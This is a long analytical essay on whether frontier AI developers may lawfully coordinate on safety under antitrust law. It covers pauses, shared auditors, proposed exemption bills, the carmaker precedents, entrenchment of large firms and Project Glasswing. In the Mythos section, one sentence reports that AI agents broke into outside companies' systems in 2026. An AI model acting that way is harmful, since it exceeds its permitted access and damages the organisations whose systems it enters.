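Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry that thinks competition has become too dangerous must persuade Congress rather than a judge. The AI subscribers rely on the same principle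 when they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. This is a good reason for a pause, but a judge would still have to weigh lives against competition, which the engineers' case seems to rule out. An antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that judges who accepted such trade-offs would soon hear many other social goals offered as excuses.

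Developers would do better to argue that an agreement helps competition. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court required a fuller analysis before condemning dentists' limits on advertising. Patients cannot easily judge dental care, so the limits might have protected them from misleading claims. Buyers cannot easily judge AI safety either, so developers could plausibly defend common rules on what a company may advertise as a safe model. Such rules would help buyers compare products, but it is much harder to see how a pause in development would do so.

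### From sharing warnings to agreeing on dates

The legal risk rises as companies move from learning about a danger to deciding together what to sell and when. The rough ranking below draws on Felstead's work and on a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms.

| Joint activity | What worries competition lawyers | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical warnings | Details that reveal a rival's plans | Low |
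| Testing each other's models | An early look at unreleased products | Low for released models, higher for others |
| Setting common standards | Rules that shut out rivals or cap quality | Depends on the rule |
| Agreeing on release dates | Customers wait longer for products | High |
| Agreeing to pause development | A direct limit on output | Highest |

Sharing warnings has the most official support. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement on cybersecurity that companies could share technical information about threats, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software, and that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies distinguished this from sharing prices, output or business plans. Telling rivals about a new jailbreak is very similar to sharing technical information about a cyber threat. But according to the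 Mondaq analysis, the statement does not settle whether companies may discuss capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

Joint testing has a short record. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says they may have done this because they feared scrutiny. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful, since the developer could still fix what a rival found, but they would also show the rival what the developer was about to sell. An outside tester who reported only the dangers it found would reduce that risk.

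The risk of a common standard depends on what it standardises. Developers who agreed on how to measure perplexity would be setting an ordinary technical standard, but if they all promised not to build a model with a perplexity below 8, they would be limiting how good their products could become. A 2004 law requires courts to judge standards organisations under the rule of reason, but it does not cover the companies that take part.

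Companies can face legal difficulties even when they want to give a government more time to review their models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of the White House's voluntary 30-day review before a model's release. Several developers might be willing to allow 90 days, but only if their rivals did the same. That agreement would delay every participant's product, so it could look like a restriction of output. Anthropic did not face this problem when it limited early access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, because it acted alone.

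The law firm Holland & Knight advises companies that the wording and form of an agreement matter. Developers that jointly fund safety research but set their own schedules face much less legal risk than those that agree to slow down. Developers can therefore cooperate in many ways, but none of these solves the problem of their racing each other.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers, once notified, also pause work on similar models, and nobody publishes related research. Work resumes after the model's developer has investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise this, and Felstead examined the antitrust risk of each.

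The simplest option is to let each developer decide for itself, under public pressure. This raises little legal concern because the developers haven't agreed to anything. But a pause by one developer alone achieves little, as Anthropic acknowledged in a June 2026 essay that Felstead discusses.

Developers could instead sign a contract that requires them to have their models tested, notify each other of failures and pause. This would be the most reliable arrangement and the riskiest. Felstead thinks a court could treat it as a plain agreement to restrict output and hold it illegal per se.

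Under the shared-auditor design, companies each sign a separate contract with the same auditor instead of with each other. The auditor tests all their models. If one company's model fails, the auditor tells the others, whose contracts require them to pause. Felstead considers this design easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. In effect, however, every company has promised to pause when a rival's model fails.

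Courts are divided over when rivals who use a common intermediary have agreed with each other. Legal 500 compares two cases about casino hotels that set room prices with the same company's software. In August 2025, the appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of a claim against hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026, the appeals court that covers New Jersey revived a claim against hotels in Atlantic City, which allegedly knew that their competitors were also giving the software confidential data. The facts differed, and both courts paid close attention to whether the software pooled such data, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). An auditor that reported one developer's test failure to all the others would be passing on confidential information, so AI companies could not rely much on the Las Vegas decision.

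The last design is a law that requires developers to pause. Companies that obey it are not conspiring, so the law largely avoids the antitrust problem. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend a company's development is a version of this idea. OpenAI and Anthropic can also lawfully join in asking Congress to limit the pace of development, although agreeing on a limit between themselves would be legally risky. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that companies do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for legislation, even if it would hurt their competitors.

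Most importantly, Felstead observes that the terms that make a private pause credible also prove an agreement. Written commitments let members know what to expect, but a plaintiff can use them to show what the companies agreed. Notices and inspection reports provide further evidence, and penalties show that members were not free to decide for themselves. Almost anything a private coalition does to raise the chance of detection, *d*, or the loss from cheating, *P*, also strengthens the case against it.

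OpenAI's charter has promised for years that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could help a rival only if the rival accepted, and the two would then have an agreement. The charter leaves the details to be settled case by case, so the promise's legality under antitrust law may never be tested.

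Companies can achieve some of what a safety agreement would by acting separately and in public. Each could publish its own limits, admit its own evaluators and let them report whether it was keeping to those limits. Rivals could then see when it slowed down and respond, much as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This is weaker than an agreement because any company can change its mind without breaking a promise to the others.

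Public offers that depend on what rivals do also carry some legal risk, because the FTC can pursue an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006, it settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. The company's chief executive had described on a public call with investors how a price war with its only rival could end. In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An offer to pause for safety is more sympathetic than an offer to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer would prefer a company to announce only what it will do regardless of its rivals.

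### When carmakers agreed not to compete

The closest precedents come from carmakers, who have twice been in legal trouble for coordinating on technology that protects the public. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers shared their patents royalty-free and, according to the government, fitted new equipment only on agreed dates.

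One allegation was that in 1964 the carmakers agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by independent companies, the carmakers found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models. They settled the lawsuit in the autumn of 1969 through a consent decree, without admitting wrongdoing. The decree forbade them to restrain each other's work on pollution controls and required them to license their patents. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

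Nominally, this was a safety coalition with pooled research and a common timetable. Sharing patents can spread a good invention quickly, but the inventor then gains no advantage over competitors. AI developers that pool all their safety research could likewise have less reason to do more.

In a similar case, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A larger tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly. From 2009 to 2014, the companies discussed tank sizes and assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel only for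 holding back technical development, and not for fixing prices or dividing customers.

The Commission told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refill the fluid. Similarly, a safety coalition should be able to set minimum standards if it leaves every member free to exceed them. If AI developers agreed not to test more thoroughly than the coalition required, they would repeat the carmakers' mistake.

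Antitrust authorities can also investigate a coalition that does more than the law requires. In 2019, the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to cut emissions more than the Trump administration wanted to require. It dropped the inquiry within months. The climate finance alliances also came under antitrust pressure, although no court ruled against them.

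Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans both agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development, so enforcers do not have to prove a formal agreement. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999, the Commission approved an agreement on these grounds between makers of nearly all of Europe's washing machines to stop selling the least efficient ones. Buyers would save on electricity, and everyone would benefit from less pollution. AI developers could cite this decision if they agreed to withdraw their least safe models. It would be less helpful in defending a pause, which would keep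 their most capable models from customers.

### The request for an exemption

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines for American companies on working with competitors. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as outdated, without a replacement. Two of the five FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson became chairman the following month. Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark", as quoted by ICLE, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

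The old guidelines would have given a pacing agreement little protection. They assured companies that the agencies would rarely challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, but this assurance did not cover agreements that were illegal per se. ICLE wants the agencies to restore the assurance, raise the limit to 25 percent for joint research, as in the EU, and give successful collaborations two years' grace if they outgrow the limit. The leading AI developers' combined market share would probably be far above either limit.

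In September, Amodei asked for something more specific, writing that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them slow development together. Altman, however, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on reassuring the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

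Current and former officials from both parties were unenthusiastic. The Mondaq analysis collects their replies:

- Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He suspected that the companies wanted rules that would keep out new competitors as well as permission to stop competing with each other.
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety. He promised a meeting to any developer with a concern and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model.
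- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already covered dangerous or defective products and contained no exemption for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law did not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security anyway.

Ferguson and Khan seldom agree about technology policy, so their shared scepticism deserves some weight. But the officials and the companies were partly discussing different things. Sharing warnings is probably lawful already, as Woodward and Kanter suggest. The harder question for the companies is whether they may agree to slow down, and none of these officials offered them permission.

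The government also has limited power to grant antitrust immunity. Agencies can promise not to sue, and judges may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive, but private plaintiffs and states can still bring cases. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies defended price-fixing partly by arguing that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not confer immunity that Congress had not authorised. The same would apply to AI companies that relied on President Trump's signature on the Accord. Only a statute, or government-supervised talks authorised by a statute, could reliably protect them.

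### Does uncertainty prevent useful cooperation?

The best evidence that antitrust concerns limit cooperation on safety comes from the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified in Congress about distillation, in which a developer copies a rival's model by training a new one on its answers. He said antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify these attacks, and had kept them from discussing how to counter them. Just Security, which reports his testimony, adds that employees of leading developers often give the same explanation in private for their limited cooperation.

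Existing legal tools have gaps. A 1984 federal law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, encourages joint research. It requires courts to use the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit. In the earlier example, this would cut damages from $1.08 billion to $360 million. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. It also suits planned projects with a written contract better than an urgent call between two researchers.

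A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether officials would challenge a proposed collaboration. These letters often take months, but the agencies can choose to work faster, as they have in an emergency. In March 2020, they promised to answer proposals related to the pandemic within seven days.

Antitrust law may not be the main obstacle. Companies that want an exemption have an interest in saying that it is, and the Just Security article was written by people who helped draft a proposal for one. They acknowledge that commercial rivalry and personal dislike may also keep the developers apart. By April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that ICLE cites, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about distillation through the Forum, though they were unsure how far they could go. That uncertainty seems to have limited their cooperation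 without stopping it. But distillation also reduces these companies' sales, which gives them a commercial reason to fight it together that they lack for, say, publishing their accidents.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce in November rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, saying developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber lobbies for business and did not report how many people replied, so the replies don't show how widely antitrust experts hold these views. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver implies.

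For sharing warnings and testing models, prompt guidance would probably remove much of the companies' fear with little harm to competition, though the history of cybersecurity suggests that some fear might remain. Some companies still hesitated after the 2014 statement, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts certain exchanges of threat information from antitrust law. Just Security concedes that the Act may hardly have changed what was legal, but says it made companies much more certain of it. Guidance would help less with a pause, because the companies' lawyers worry about a law that seems to forbid one and about plaintiffs whom no agency controls.

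### The bills before Congress

Felstead has proposed amending the research Act to cover limits on output that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability in a model. The limits would have to be temporary, public and open to review. He does not want a general exemption for developers, because the AI industry is already concentrated.

A bipartisan group introduced a broader measure, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, on 23 July 2026. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks led it in the Senate, and Bob Latta and George Whitesides in the House. The bill would protect companies that share information or help each other with six kinds of risk. These include models that help make weapons of mass destruction, theft or distillation by China and three other countries, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. It would also let companies coordinate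 delays in developing or releasing a model, which is more than most of the officials seemed to contemplate in their replies.

To guard against abuse, the bill would require a company to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks. The company would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay, and the Department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse. Price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts would remain illegal, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which lists Google among the bill's supporters.

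The requirement to act only for safety may be hard to meet. Plaintiffs would point out that a joint delay can also raise profits, and the company would have to persuade a court that profit played no part in its decision. The requirement is a sensible protection for customers, but cautious lawyers might advise against a long pause because of it.

Supporters also tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Latta offered an exemption that covered coordinated delays. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier that year.

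By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Congress had enacted any of these exemptions or that the agencies had issued new guidelines or a review letter on AI safety. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker, lists no Senate action after the bill's introduction. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The cybersecurity law they used as a model also has an uncertain future. A bipartisan House draft would extend it to 2035, but Roll Call reports that political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal.

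## Do safety coalitions entrench the largest companies?

A coalition entrenches its members if it gives them a lasting gain in market or political power that they did not earn with better products. A developer may win customers from its rivals for years because its models are safer, which is ordinary competition. The coalition is entrenching its members if rivals lose those customers because they could not afford an audit, had no say in the tests or never got a tool that the members shared. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was expressing this worry when he spoke of "moat-digging".

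The risk that a safety coalition entrenches the largest companies grows with the rewards that make the coalition effective. If insurers and government buyers demand a safety certificate, companies have a strong reason to join and keep their promises, but a company that cannot get the certificate may lose most of its business. Without that demand, the certificate would neither exclude companies nor change their behaviour.

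### What Sacks and Karpf object to

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has made the accusation most often. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators to serve an industry instead of the public. After Amodei's second essay, Sacks wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He also thinks the companies can slow down without Washington's permission, as *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported. He said in CBS News'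 *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic".

*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments. Start-up investors tend to gain from light rules, just as large developers may gain from heavy ones, so neither side is a disinterested judge of the public interest.

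Karpf attacks Amodei from the other direction. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks all of his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, because they would make its rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He also expects the proposals to change whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Sacks wants less regulation, whereas Karpf wants regulators to use the powers they already have and to stop letting companies design the rules. So Sacks can accept a voluntary pledge like the White House Accord, while Karpf would see it as part of the problem.

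### What compliance costs a small company

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety programme costs every company $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on the programme, while a company with $50 million would spend 40 percent. If the programme exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, no participating company would spend more than 4 percent.

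Illinois set the same threshold in SB 315, a frontier safety law enacted in summer 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and that its heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California and New York use the same revenue test. Illinois was the first state to require these large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

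A large company cannot avoid the stricter rules by putting its models in a small subsidiary, because the revenue test includes affiliates. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an affiliate as any business that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controller. A start-up in which a large company holds only a minority stake would probably still qualify for the lighter rules, since such a stake does not usually confer control.

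A ten-person start-up is very unlikely to reach the $500 million revenue threshold in these laws, so a common form of the complaint does not apply to them. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic can afford complex compliance rules and a ten-person start-up cannot. It compares such rules to a drug approval process that is designed by the makers of brand-name drugs and too expensive for makers of generics. That would be a fair objection to a rule without a threshold, though the article gives no figures for what testing costs.

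Thresholds create another problem, because crossing one can be expensive. In the example, a company with revenue of $499 million pays nothing, but one with $501 million owes $20 million a year, or about 40 percent of its profit if its margin is 10 percent. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen showed in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that an unusually large number of firms stop at 49. An AI start-up that doubles its sales every year is unlikely to stop growing to avoid an audit, but it might sell itself to a much larger company that already has auditors and a safety team, and the market would lose a competitor.

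A charge that rises with revenue avoids the jump. If a shared auditor charged every developer 0.04 percent of its revenue, the $50 billion company would still pay $20 million, while the $500 million company would pay $200,000. The large companies would then subsidise their smaller rivals' audits, which they are unlikely to volunteer to do.

Sacks's point about custom models concerns the number of models more than the size of the company. A developer with a single model family can spread the cost of a test over millions of users, but a business that adapts dozens of small models to its own tasks might have to test each one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei answers that mandatory testing should apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism in any decision to block a model. Most custom models would fall far below a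 threshold like the one in Illinois. California's law is narrower and covers only developers that themselves use that much computing power, so a business that makes small changes to somebody else's frontier model is exempt.

But the exemption assumes that small models are harmless. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly includes a warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may eventually pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. If that happens, lawmakers will have to choose between leaving dangerous models untested and imposing the costs that Sacks describes.

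Legislators will also have to decide whether to raise the computing threshold as computing gets cheaper. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold stays the same, the rules will cover many companies much smaller than OpenAI, but if it rises, they will not cover future models as capable as today's best. The revenue test makes this choice easier, because developers above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue have lighter duties and no compulsory audit.

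### Whose models suit the tests?

Coalition members can also disadvantage rivals by writing standards that their own products meet most easily. The classic American case is *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), which concerned the pipes that protect electrical wires in buildings. Most of these pipes were steel, and a private fire-safety association was about to vote on whether to approve plastic ones in its model code, which many states and cities copied into law with little or no change.

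The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association found that the companies had got around its rules without breaking any. But a jury decided that they had unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded Indian Head, which made plastic pipes, $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law then triples. Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which companies may lawfully do together. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict because the association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake in the vote.

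AI developers might not need to pack a standards meeting with supporters to get rules that favor them. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. Even an honest committee will tend to write rules for the kind of product its members know. A standard might, for example, require a developer to monitor how people use its model and to withdraw it if something goes wrong. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can do both, but one that publishes its model's weights can't do either, because anybody may keep a copy and run it privately.

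Such a rule does exclude developers of these open-weight models, but that does not make it a pretext. People can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and no later correction will reach every copy. The opposing argument is that open models keep the market competitive. In July, Sacks warned that labelling Chinese open models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He cited Thinking Machines and Cursor, American start-ups that further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data.

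A fairer standard would be how much danger an open model adds beyond what criminals can already get elsewhere. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took this approach in 2024, when it advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict the models until there was better evidence of added harm. An independent body could apply the same test to each new model as capabilities grow, but a committee of companies that sell closed models would have a conflict of interest.

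A shared test has given large developers an advantage before, apparently without anyone planning it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which users compare the answers of two anonymous models. A few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the data from users' comparisons, which can help a developer train models to score well. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller competitor, and the ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but private tests were still most useful to companies with many versions to try.

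OpenAI's suggestion of perplexity as a common measure raises the same issue in reverse, because developers facing a limit on capability would want their models to look less capable. A base model's perplexity doesn't reflect the later stages of training, so a limit based on it would restrict a company less if its advantage came from those stages. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the measure for that reason, but a developer with different strengths would want a say in how the coalition combines it with other tests.

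### When a pledge becomes a law

The White House Accord says that its four layers of control "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". According to the newsletter AI Central, the Accord is valuable to the companies because of this line. If Congress turned the Accord into law, the leading developers would comply from the first day because they already do most of what it asks, while open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would have to start from nothing.

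The plastic pipe case shows that governments sometimes adopt an industry's rules almost word for word. But Congress has not adopted the Accord so far, and the leading House bill goes much further. The four layers would also be a fairly low barrier. A company with several hundred employees can appoint a board committee and an internal team, so most of the expense would come from the audit, and a revenue threshold could exempt small companies from that.

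Developers have also offered Congress much more detailed drafts. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation that would build on recent and pending state laws. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that a frontier developer produced a full framework while federal policymakers were still looking for an approach. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thinks "capture" is the wrong word for this, because large companies do not need to capture rules that they originated.

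A legislator with few technical staff may well start from a company's draft, and whatever the company left out can then be hard to add. But OpenAI's plan borrows from laws that state legislators had written or were already debating, so some of its content came from outside the industry. Readers can also check such a draft for terms that go against its author's interests. Amodei's outline contains some, including the government's power to block models and companies' continued exposure to lawsuits.

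### Early access to Mythos

A coalition can give its members something valuable and withhold it from everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. To keep the model from criminals, Anthropic gave it only to Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations, so that they could repair critical software. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike.

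Madhavi Singh criticised the project in the online magazine ProMarket, arguing that Google could use Mythos to secure its browser before competing browser makers could check theirs. Once criminals had a similar model, those competitors would be more exposed, and customers would have a reason to prefer Google. She argued that CrowdStrike gained a similar advantage over smaller security companies. She also wrote that it was unclear how the organisers had decided which companies run critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing.

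Singh also compares Mythos to GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI once held back as too dangerous, and recalls that the large-scale harm OpenAI feared never came. She notes that some critics regard the secrecy around Mythos as marketing. The comparison is weaker now, since AI agents broke into outside companies' systems later in 2026.

Anthropic could not have given Mythos to everybody without also giving it to attackers, so some exclusion was unavoidable. Outsiders also gained from the project. The Linux Foundation, which supports free software used by companies worldwide, was a partner, and fixing a flaw in shared software protects competitors as well as members. But a small browser company outside the project still had to find the flaws in its own code without Mythos.

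Singh also thinks the project may break antitrust law. Anthropic decided on its own to withhold the model, and a company acting alone does not violate Section 1. But she argues that the members may be acting together when they exchange sensitive information or keep it from others. She wants the Justice Department to examine how long the exclusive access lasts and whether members use Mythos only for repairs, not to improve their products. She also wants it to ensure that the members' best practices do not become an industry standard that keeps others out.

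The length of the head start probably matters most. A few weeks would let members fix the worst flaws before anybody could exploit them, and would hardly change which browser people use. A year might be long enough for business customers to switch suppliers. Anthropic could also publish its criteria for membership and let any company that met them apply. This would have little downside for Anthropic if it chose the first members for good reasons.

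### Companies that own parts of their rivals

Several of the companies that would have to monitor each other in a coalition also profit from each other's success. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, though its stake is probably smaller now because OpenAI has since sold new shares to other investors. AI Central reports that Microsoft will also receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. It also reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet, which also owns part of Anthropic, booked about $28.7 billion in AI-related gains. These are paper gains on shares that neither company sold.

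Owning a stake in a rival reduces a company's incentive to compete with it. In a hypothetical case, a cloud company owns 15 percent of a developer and competes with it for a customer who would bring either of them $30 million in profit. The cloud company's stake would earn it $4.5 million even if it lost the customer, so winning is worth $25.5 million more than losing, instead of $30 million. If the developer also rents computers from the cloud company and would pay it another $10 million in rent to serve this customer, the difference falls to $15.5 million. In this example, the computing contract weakens competition more than the shares do.

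Economists disagree about how much shared ownership weakens competition. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that airline tickets cost 3 to 7 percent more because the same investment funds owned shares in competing airlines. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) studied the same question and found no such effect. The ownership ties in AI are more direct because a competitor, rather than a fund, owns the shares. But Alphabet's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary voting rights, which makes it harder for them to tell Anthropic whom to compete with.

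Regulators have examined these partnerships but have not broken them up. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that the deals could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers they invest in. By March 2025, Britain's competition authority had decided that none of the three partnerships qualified for a merger investigation. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the relationship.

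These investments would exist without a safety coalition, but they leave a coalition with fewer members whose interests are independent. If Anthropic broke a shared promise, Alphabet would lose money by exposing it. Microsoft would likewise lose money by exposing OpenAI, a fellow member of the Frontier Model Forum. A coalition could ask members to abstain from votes on the conduct of companies they hold a stake in, but with only six signatories, there might then be few votes left.

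### Pledges that hold off a law

Voluntary pledges can also increase companies' political power by making the public less supportive of regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials in experiments, and asked what the government should do. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which suggests that a broad coalition can do more to hold off a law than one company's promise.

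The Accord does little to explain the lack of a federal AI law. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled and that Republicans in Congress were following President Trump, who opposed it. The next Congress will be a better test of whether the Accord impedes legislation. If Democrats propose compulsory audits in 2027 and the companies reply that the Accord already provides them, they will be using the pledge to argue against a law that its signatories said might make sense.

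Critics sometimes accuse the companies of seeking strict rules to crush small rivals, and also of making weak promises to avoid strict rules. A company could do both at different times, but it would be odd to want both at once. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They worried less about heavy rules written to benefit large companies, which is what Sacks fears.

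Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exert this influence. Fifteen of the experts mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 influence over academic researchers. Nine mentioned companies' control over information, which matters because outsiders know little about unreleased models. These are a small group's opinions, given before the events of 2026, so they are better evidence of how capture might work than of how common it is.

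Karpf expects embedded evaluators to come under similar pressure. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills, working beside those employees for a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for one of those jobs. Amodei cites the officials who work inside large banks as a precedent, but Karpf points out that they are there only because the government requires it, and that the banks fear its fines.

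The companies' positions on regulation do not fit a single strategy. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want burdensome rules to keep out small competitors. Anthropic was lukewarm about the bill, but supported the lighter laws that California, New York and Illinois passed later. OpenAI has since become friendlier to state regulation, perhaps because the risks now look more serious, or because some regulation seems inevitable.

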